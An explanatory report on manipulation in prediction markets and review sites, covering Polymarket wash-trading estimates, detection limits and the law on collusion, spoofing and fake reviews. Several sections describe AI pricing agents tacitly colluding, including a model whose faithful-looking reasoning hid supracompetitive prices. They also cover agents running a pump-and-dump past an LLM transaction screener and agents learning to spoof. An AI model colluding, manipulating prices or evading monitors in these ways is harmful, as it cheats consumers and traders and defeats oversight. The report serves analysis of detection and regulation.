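The algorithm flagged 24% of all contracts ever traded. It found almost no wash trading before mid-2024, but the flagged share of weekly volume reached nearly 60% in December 2024. That share was below 5% for most of the summer of 2025 and about 20% in early October.

| Type of market | Share of contracts flagged, whole period | Highest weekly share |
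|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90% (October 2024) |
| Elections | 17% | 95% (March 2025) |
| Politics | 12% | 60% (December 2024) |
| Crypto | 3% | 21% (October 2025) |

These figures count contracts rather than dollars, which probably makes the problem look larger. $1,000 buys a million contracts priced at a tenth of a cent each. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, people traded 326.5 million contracts worth only $2.6 million, and the algorithm flagged 98.5% of them.

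The wash traders probably hoped to receive free tokens. Polymarket charged no trading fees, and many users expected it to launch a token and give it to active traders. Wash traders could place such trades by hand or with an ordinary script, and the study contains no evidence that AI agents were involved.

### How far to trust the estimate

There is no list of proven wash traders to test the algorithm against, and the researchers emphasise that their figures are estimates, as Fortune (2025) reported. They did compare the results with evidence that the algorithm had not used:

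- **Money transfers:** Direct payments connected 1,028 wallets that had traded 792 million contracts, nearly all on sports, and lost only $511 altogether. The algorithm flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group.
- **Speed:** Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those with high scores typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those with low scores.
- **An older method:** *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021) looks for groups whose trades leave every member with the same holdings as before. The new algorithm flagged 80.5% of the volume that this method flagged on Polymarket, while the older method flagged only 26.5% of what the new one did.

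The older method flagged less than a fifth of the internal trading in many of the clusters that the researchers had identified from names, payments and trading records. It was clearly missing a lot, so the extra volume is probably not just false alarms.

The new algorithm also misses some schemes. It flagged none of the trading in one cluster of about 1,800 wallets, even though nearly all were created within 18 minutes of one another. It also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, including those on whether Trump or Harris would win in 2024, because no cutoff separated suspicious wallets from the rest. The crypto research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was wash trading, so the lack of flags there is weak evidence that the market was free of it.

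*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets. It flagged a trade only if a wallet traded with itself or two wallets swapped sides within about four minutes, and it describes the result as a lower bound. The median also measures wash trading in the typical market rather than its share of all volume. Sirolly and colleagues found wash trading in fewer than 10% of markets, so the typical market could be nearly clean even if a quarter of all volume was fake.

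### What Kalshi and Polymarket report

A Kalshi spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company requires customers to verify their identity and reports all trades daily to its regulator, the CFTC. For the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi reported more than 150 investigations, more than 100 blocked trades by potential insiders, more than 20 referrals to law enforcement and five disciplinary actions. By late October, Polymarket had investigated "dozens" of bets on the midterm elections, and at least two of the cases had gone to the CFTC, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

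These figures don't include how many trades the companies' software flagged or how many of those flags were false, so outsiders can't work out how accurate the software is. Five disciplinary actions from 150 investigations might mean that most suspicions were unfounded or that most cases were still open.

Much of the detection effort is aimed at insiders. NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* reports that Kalshi compares its customers with campaign staff named in election finance records, but that at least one person listed there still bet on a race they were working on. The recommendations Kalshi accepted from an independent committee in November also concern insider trading (Analysis Group's *Kalshi Adopts Surveillance Recommendations from Independent Committee* (2026)). To stop an insider, an exchange needs to know where one customer works, but that doesn't help it find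 a thousand accounts that belong to one operator.

### False alarms among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector can flag more real users than false accounts when false accounts are rare. If 1% of a million accounts are false, a detector that flags 95% of the false accounts and 1% of real users will flag 9,500 false accounts and 9,900 real users.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 10,000 | 9,500 |
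| Real | 990,000 | 9,900 |

Slightly more than half of the 19,400 flagged accounts belong to real people. If only one account in a thousand were false, the detector would flag 950 false accounts and 9,990 real ones, so 91% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the platform does next. If it leaves the flagged accounts out of a rating, 500 false accounts and 980,100 real ones remain, so the share of false accounts falls from 1% to 0.05%. The rating becomes much more trustworthy, although it ignores 1% of honest users. But a platform that closes accounts or withholds winnings needs much better evidence against each person.

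A second test can clear most of the real accounts that the first test flagged by mistake. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will flag 9,025 of the 9,500 false accounts and only 99 of the 9,900 real ones. Judging accounts in groups helps for the same reason. A detector that flags 1% of real accounts and 95% of false ones should flag at most one account in a cluster of 20 honest accounts, and about 19 in a cluster of 20 false ones.

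Repeated flags may not be independent evidence of manipulation, because the detector may keep making the same mistake about people who behave unusually for good reasons. In a simulation by Nandi and colleagues, a trained detector flagged 15% of the sessions of an honest, large market maker. Running it again on the same firm would not help much. The detector could also flag many honest traders at once if they use the same software.

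### Reading an agent's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, so reading that reasoning may be another way to detect collusion. Lee and Park tested this with nine models that set prices against copies of themselves for 300 rounds, comparing the agents' reasoning with their behaviour.

*Structural faithfulness* is whether the agent named the factors that affected its prices. Lee and Park used another model to list every claim about cause and effect in the agent's reasoning, such as "my competitor's price affects my sales". They then tested which numbers in the pricing data helped to predict later ones, and compared the results with the listed claims. *Intent faithfulness* is whether the agent's stated attitude matched its actions. They classified both the reasoning and the price in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and measured how much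 the two sets of labels differed.

These are some of the results with two sellers:

| Model | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Structural faithfulness (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −220% | 0.67 | 0.35 |

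GPT-5 described the causes of its prices almost perfectly while keeping them well above the competitive level, so a regulator who looked only for inaccurate reasoning would have had no reason to investigate it. Mistral 7B, a small open model, also earned profits above the competitive level, but its reasoning contained no cooperative language. Structural faithfulness and collusion were not significantly related across the nine models, although that sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship.

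Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning can't be relied on alone, which seems right. Their title makes the stronger claim that such monitoring cannot detect collusion, but it could have done so in the Claude models. When these agents wrote that they intended to cooperate, they priced accordingly, and Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised this from the text.

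Sonnet's low structural score may also partly reflect the method. If two sellers both hold their price at $1.92 for 280 rounds, neither price changes, so a statistical test can't detect that one influences the other. The agents write that they are watching their competitor, and that could be true. Similarly, matching a competitor's high price counts as neutral, even when that is how the sellers collude.

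Tran and Yu's test, which forces one agent to deviate, avoids these problems, but it works only in a market that researchers can copy. Agents' written reasoning is available wherever an operator keeps it.

### Schemes that pass every transaction check

A pump-and-dump can consist of actions that are ordinary on their own, such as creating a token, praising it, buying some and selling it later, as in the MOON scheme on the virtual exchange. In that simulation, a language model screened each agent's proposed transactions and could allow, flag or block them. Its input included the agent's name, the proposed action, a limited memory and up to five of that agent's own earlier messages. According to Li and colleagues, the input did not include the agent's assigned role, the messages sent to the agent or the conversation among the other agents.

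The program therefore could not connect GoldenWhale's private request for promotion with CryptoGuru's public prediction and HappyTrader's purchase. It also could not act on messages, of which agents produced 6,037 across eight runs, and blocking a sale did not withdraw the advertising that preceded it. In the runs with screening, the program flagged most of the requests it classified as suspicious without blocking them.

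To find such schemes, Li and colleagues read the records in sequence and graded the evidence. At the lowest level, the messages and requests fit a known scheme. At the middle level, the participants' holdings also change as the scheme would require. At the highest level, the records show that somebody lost money or could not sell because of the scheme. MOON seems to reach only the middle level, since HappyTrader apparently got its money back.

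Even in their own simulation, the researchers could not prove which request had changed a balance, because the logs had no number linking requests to balance changes. On the internet, the private message might be on Telegram, the promotion on X and the sale on an exchange, and no single company would have all three records.

### The same model without a plan

Accounts that run on the same model but have different owners are the hardest to judge, because the network method could place them in a dense cluster even though nobody coordinated them.

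The mistake lies in the comparison with chance. Suppose that each account has a 10% probability, *p*, of buying a certain contract after some piece of news. Two independent accounts will both buy it 1% of the time. If their decisions have a correlation of *r*, the probability that both buy is

*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

If the correlation between two accounts is 0.68, the level that Begin and colleagues measured among forecasters on the same model, the chance that both buy is 7.1%. Among 1,000 accounts, about 35,000 pairs would then buy together, instead of the 5,000 expected from the usual calculation. Investigators should compare the accounts with others on the same model, but they rarely know which model an account uses.

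One owner's agents may get their money from the same source and send their profits to the same place. They may also divide the work, whereas agents that only share a model tend to do the same thing. Investigators could also give the suspected model the same news the agents had and ask it what to do. If it usually buys, the shared model is enough to explain why the accounts all bought. But this test requires knowing the agents' instructions, and a popular set of instructions could make thousands of separately owned agents act alike.

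A false report like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulation makes manipulation even harder to detect, because only the report's author may have a plan. Investigators who looked only for a link between the sellers would find nothing. They would do better to ask who published the report and who had bet on a price fall before it came out.

### Personhood, agent identifiers and activity logs

Better information about who is behind an account would make many of these cases easier. Three proposals would provide different parts of it.

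| Measure | What it would show | What it would miss | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | That each account belongs to a different person | Whether that person or an agent uses the account | Someone has to check a document or biometric data |
| Agent identifier | Which agents share an operator or a model | Agents that nobody registers | It can connect an owner's activities on different sites |
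| Activity log | What an agent read, wrote and did, and in what order | Anything done outside the logged system | It can reveal messages, holdings and strategy |

Proof of personhood would help most with count-based signals, such as ratings and polls. With a well-designed system, a site could verify that a customer is a unique person without learning which person. The operator of a swarm would then have to borrow or buy other people's credentials. At $20 each, accounts for 25 fake reviews would cost $500, compared with $3 at the 12-cent price of verifying an Amazon account. Proof of personhood wouldn't stop someone with enough money from moving a market price through one account. A thousand real people who own similar agents would also all pass the check.

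An agent identifier would be more useful in that last case, because it could show that the thousand agents share a model but not an operator. It would have to be hard to forge, and harder to steal than the identity tokens on Moltbook. To protect privacy, the platform could publish the model's name and disclose the operator's name only to investigators. Honest operators would be the most likely to register, though, so agents without an identifier would need to face consequences, such as having their ratings count for less.

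Activity logs would reveal the most. In an append-only log, nobody can change or delete an entry without leaving a trace. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used one in *Institutional AI*, a simulation in which pairs of AI agents chose how much of several goods to sell. When the agents faced public rules, penalties and a log of enforcement, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. A written ban alone made no reliable difference. The penalties depended on having evidence. However, because logging and penalties were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show that logging by itself deters collusion.

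Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also note that privacy law limits how far companies can pool their logs. As a compromise, each operator could keep its log private and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. An investigator with a good reason to see the log could then check that it had not been altered. The fingerprint would not prove that the operator had recorded everything.

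Polymarket and Kalshi show the trade-off between public records and verified identities. Anyone could create Polymarket wallets without proving who they were, and Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia found one cluster of 109,142 wallets. A cluster that large would be hard to build from verified customers. But the researchers could find it only because Polymarket's records show which wallet made each trade. Kalshi publishes its order books without its customers' identities, so outsiders have to trust the company's own surveillance.

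An exchange could verify its customers privately and publish their trades under code names that change from one market to the next. Outsiders could then look for suspicious clusters in each market without following anyone's bets across the site. But they would get more false alarms, because the Columbia algorithm relies on each wallet's record across all markets. In a single thin market, two strangers may trade mostly with each other because few others are trading.

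## What the law requires when agents move a price or a rating

Showing that a thousand accounts acted together isn't enough to prove that anyone broke the law. Competition law generally requires an agreement between rivals, and agents can keep prices high without one. Market manipulation law usually requires intent or recklessness, which courts look for in the people behind a program. The European Union can also penalise trades for their effect on the price. Fake reviews are the easiest case, because a review by an invented customer is false whether a person or an agent wrote it.

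### Agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Tacit collusion is neither a contract nor a conspiracy, and the Supreme Court described it in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful". If two pricing agents kept prices high, as in the earlier experiments, a US court would probably find no violation as long as their owners had chosen and instructed them separately. A plaintiff would need evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the owners, or conduct that made business sense only if the rivals had agreed on it.

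EU law also covers a "concerted practice", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. This still requires some kind of contact, which can happen through software. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking system, whose administrator sent them a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies could be presumed to have taken part if they knew of the message and did not distance themselves from it, but that sending the message did not by itself prove they had read it.

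The US Justice Department and eight states used a similar theory against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to their August 2024 complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data, knowing that their rivals did the same and that the software would base its recommendations on all of it. Under this theory, the landlords did not have to talk to each other, because each had joined the arrangement through its contract with RealPage.

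RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Under its terms, the software may not use rivals' confidential data to recommend current rents, and RealPage may train its models on that data only if it is at least a year old. The company must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement left the government's theory against RealPage untested at trial.

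That theory depended on the pooled data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, goes somewhat further. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The data doesn't have to be confidential, so the definition could arguably cover two shops that each give the same language model their rivals' public prices. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy or if somebody coerces another person to adopt its recommendations, so two shops that independently choose the same model would still be safe.

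The law's larger effect may be on procedure. Complaints under California's competition statute no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the defendants. More cases could therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including the instructions companies gave their agents.

### Intent, recklessness and effect

The CFTC regards many prediction-market contracts as swaps, a broad class of derivatives under the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) introduced the first two rules in this table:

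| Rule | State of mind | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC Rule 180.1, on fraud and deceptive schemes | Intent or recklessness | None needed |
| CFTC Rule 180.2, on price manipulation | Intent to create an artificial price | An artificial price that the trader caused, unless the charge is attempted manipulation |
| US ban on spoofing | Intent to cancel the order before anyone accepts it | None needed |
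| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on trades and orders | None needed | A false signal or an abnormal price, or the likelihood of one |

To be reckless, a person must have acted so far below normal standards of care that it is hard to believe they didn't know what they were doing.

Rule 180.1 doesn't require the deceiver to buy or sell anything. In principle, it could apply to someone who invents a poll without placing a bet, if the CFTC could connect the deception to a contract. But the rule doesn't force traders to reveal everything they know. Levin, Deegan and colleagues explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (2026) that silence about important information is generally lawful unless it makes a statement misleading or the trader breaches a duty to the source.

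The CFTC brought its first manipulation case involving a prediction market against George Santos, over his bets on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. According to Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), Santos bought "yes" contracts, posted a question about which suit to wear to the speech, and sold after the price rose. He later posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes afterwards began buying "no" contracts. The CFTC based its case on his misleading statements because it could not easily have charged him with insider trading for using information about his own plans.

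Trading is harder to prosecute when it involves no false statement. In 2018, a federal judge rejected the CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW, whose bids had raised the settlement price of a contract it held. The judge found that the firm had been willing to trade at those prices and believed the contract was worth more. A trader with an honest reason to buy can therefore move a settlement price in its own favor without breaking the law.

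The 2010 statute behind the CFTC's rules allows a civil penalty of the greater of $1 million or three times the gain for each act of manipulation, before later inflation adjustments. Santos settled for much less, agreeing to give up about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading on registered exchanges for three years. If those payments were the only cost, a manipulator would expect to profit whenever the chance of getting caught was below 50%. Adding Kalshi's fine of about four times his profit lowers that threshold to about 17%.

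Under the EU's regulation, by contrast, an authority doesn't have to show why somebody placed an order that gave a false signal about supply, demand or price. The trader has to show a legitimate reason and compliance with an accepted market practice. The false price doesn't have to last for any minimum time, either. The Court of Justice ruled this under the previous EU law in *IMC Securities* (2011), so pushing the price in the last ten seconds before settlement could count as manipulation.

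This broader test applies only to certain financial instruments, mainly those that trade on EU venues and others whose value depends on them. An election contract on an overseas website may well fall outside it. Criminal penalties under EU law generally require intent.

### What prediction markets may list

US law also puts duties on the exchange. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* describes the three that matter most for event contracts. An exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must also be able to prevent manipulation through surveillance and enforcement, and have rules against abusive trading.

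The first duty doesn't depend on intent, so it would apply even if agents distorted a settlement source by accident. But it doesn't specify how cheap manipulation must be to make a contract unacceptable. CFTC staff warned in March 2026 that contracts decided by one person or a small group may carry a higher risk, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. But a daily song chart reflects the choices of millions of listeners, and half a million fake streams were still enough to put "Earrings" in first place. A better test would compare the cost of changing the settlement source with the amount that people can win. The duty applies only to registered exchanges, so it doesn't cover Polymarket's overseas site.

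Exchanges can set stricter rules themselves. Kalshi prohibits people from trading on an outcome if they have any influence on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". This rule would cover an operator whose agents stream a song or vote on a leaderboard, even if nobody could prove that the votes changed the result. Read literally, the rule would also stop every voter from betting on an election, so Kalshi has to decide when to enforce it.

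On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final rule on event contracts, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule concerns when the agency can ban contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. Under the version it proposed in June, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency would weigh a contract's value as a source of information against threats to market integrity. Elections are not among the listed activities, so the general duties on manipulation matter more for election contracts.

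Another new rule could help investigators link accounts. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. States are challenging the CFTC's claim to be the only regulator of these markets. Levy notes that half of the states have laws that broadly ban betting on elections. Courts have yet to settle whether state or federal law prevails.

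### False reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews, in effect since October 2024, prohibits a business from writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or used the product. The rule covers AI-written reviews as well as star ratings without text. A business that buys reviews of its own products violates the rule if it knew or should have known that they were false.

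The rule also prohibits paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, so it would cover the Amazon sellers who refunded customers for five-star reviews. The maximum civil penalty was $53,088 per violation in 2025, but the FTC must show that the business knew, or clearly should have known, that its conduct was illegal. If each review counted as one violation, the 25 reviews that cost about $484 in the earlier example could bring a penalty of up to about $1.3 million. The FTC began enforcement with warning letters, which it sent to ten companies in December 2025 about possible violations.

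The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act banned fake reviews from April 2025. Unlike the FTC's rule, it also requires websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. In June 2025, after an investigation begun under the older law, Amazon promised the authority that it would improve its detection of fake reviews and punish the sellers and reviewers responsible.

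Neither law prohibits a real customer from using AI to describe a real experience. A thousand customers could post nearly identical reviews because they all used the same model, and none of the reviews would be fake.

### When an operator orders a swarm to buy

Suppose an operator tells a thousand agents to buy a candidate's contracts until the odds pass 50%, so that a newspaper will report the new figure. Manipulation law fits this case much better than competition law, because the operator wants a false price and the instructions may be written proof of that intent. Competition law is little help, because one owner's agents can't form a conspiracy between competitors.

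The operator would argue that they sincerely thought the candidate was underrated. Using many accounts wouldn't disprove that, since a trader may hide a purchase just to avoid driving up the price. The case against the operator would be stronger if the agents also traded with each other or posted as independent supporters. Wash trading is illegal in itself, and the CFTC listed it in a February 2026 advisory as one of the practices it can police in event contracts, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

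### When an agent learns to manipulate

A firm might tell its trading agent only to maximise profit, and the agent might learn to push a settlement price, as trained programs have done in simulations. A charge under Rule 180.2 would probably fail because the firm did not intend to create a false price. A spoofing charge would have a similar problem. In a May 2026 settlement over Treasury futures, the CFTC alleged that a human trader had placed orders intending to cancel them (Orrick, *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market*, 2026). An agent's orders may follow the same pattern without any person having that intent.

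The CFTC could argue that the firm was reckless, particularly if it ignored an earlier warning. The law firm Clifford Chance disputes the CFTC's approach to reckless manipulation, arguing that the standard of intent from securities law should apply because Congress took the statute's key words from that law. Even that standard may not protect the accused firm, because US appeals courts generally accept a severe form of recklessness in securities fraud cases. It is less clear whether failing to test an agent is severe enough.

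In the EU, an authority could act without proving intent if the market abuse rules covered the instrument. Investment firms that use trading algorithms must also have controls to stop the algorithms from breaking those rules.

The simplest reform would be to make US operators liable for what their agents do to prices, whatever the operators intended. Operators would then have a reason to look for manipulation before a regulator did. But honest orders also move thin markets. In the five-line order book, any $100 purchase raised the odds by seven points. A trader who had to justify every such move might leave, making the market even thinner.

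A narrower proposal is to require operators to test and monitor their agents, and to hold operators liable if they don't. That would be fairer to a careful firm, but the available tests, such as Tran and Yu's forced deviations, are imperfect. A firm also should not be able to satisfy the duty by telling its agent to obey the law, because a written ban did not reliably reduce collusion in the simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues.

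Regulators could take on some of the monitoring. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight: controls beside each model that act within milliseconds, monitoring by the firm, regulators' own agents that look for patterns across firms, and independent auditors. Their example is an agent that learns to spoof, as Byrd's own trading agent had. The regulators' agents could find patterns that no single firm can see, but they would collect anonymised data, so somebody would still have to identify the operators. The plan also suits banks better than people who connect their own agents to a brokerage account, unless the broker runs the controls for them.

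The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should address agents that learn to collude on prices by prohibiting certain pricing algorithms instead of looking for an agreement. Investigators would feed an algorithm different prices and see whether it rewards rivals for high prices and punishes them for low ones. Competitive sellers also respond to price cuts, so the results may be hard to interpret. The ban would also miss agents that keep charging high prices without punishing rivals for low ones, as many did in Lee's experiment.

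### When a thousand customers' agents make the same trade

Finally, suppose a thousand people let agents built on the same model manage their accounts, and all the agents buy the same contract after the same headline. The customers have no agreement, because they have never heard of each other. No one intends to manipulate the price either, since each agent is trying to make money for its owner. Even the EU's test fits poorly, because each order reflects genuine demand and no single customer has made the price abnormal.

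The answer changes if somebody caused the reaction on purpose. A person who publishes a false report to make the agents buy could be liable under Rule 180.1, and the US statute separately prohibits knowingly or recklessly false reports about market conditions that tend to affect commodity prices. The model's provider could also be liable if it secretly favoured contracts it owned.

Without such a person, there is nobody obvious to punish. One proposal is to apply position limits to all the accounts that use one model, as exchanges could already do for accounts with one owner. This would cap the size of the combined order, but once strangers' bets had used up the limit, other customers of the model would be unable to trade. They could avoid the limit by switching to another model, which might well make the same trade.

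One objection to making the provider liable for the combined effect is that it can test how a model reacts to a headline but may not know how much money its customers will trade on that reaction. Acting alike is also desirable when the news is true, because it can make the price more accurate, as in Ross and colleagues' simulation. A liability rule would have to distinguish true news from false, and a provider often couldn't do so in time.

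Rules for the market itself can work without finding anyone at fault. Exchanges could require agents to disclose which model they use, publish how much of the trading depends on each model, and pause trading in a contract after its price jumps suddenly. A pause gives people time to check the news, but it also delays traders who have already checked it and want to correct the price. Brokers could instead spread their customers' automated orders over several minutes, but Wang and Saxena's simulation showed that varied schedules stop working once there are enough agents. Customers whose orders went last would also get worse prices, so brokers would need a fair way to set the sequence, such as drawing it at random each time.
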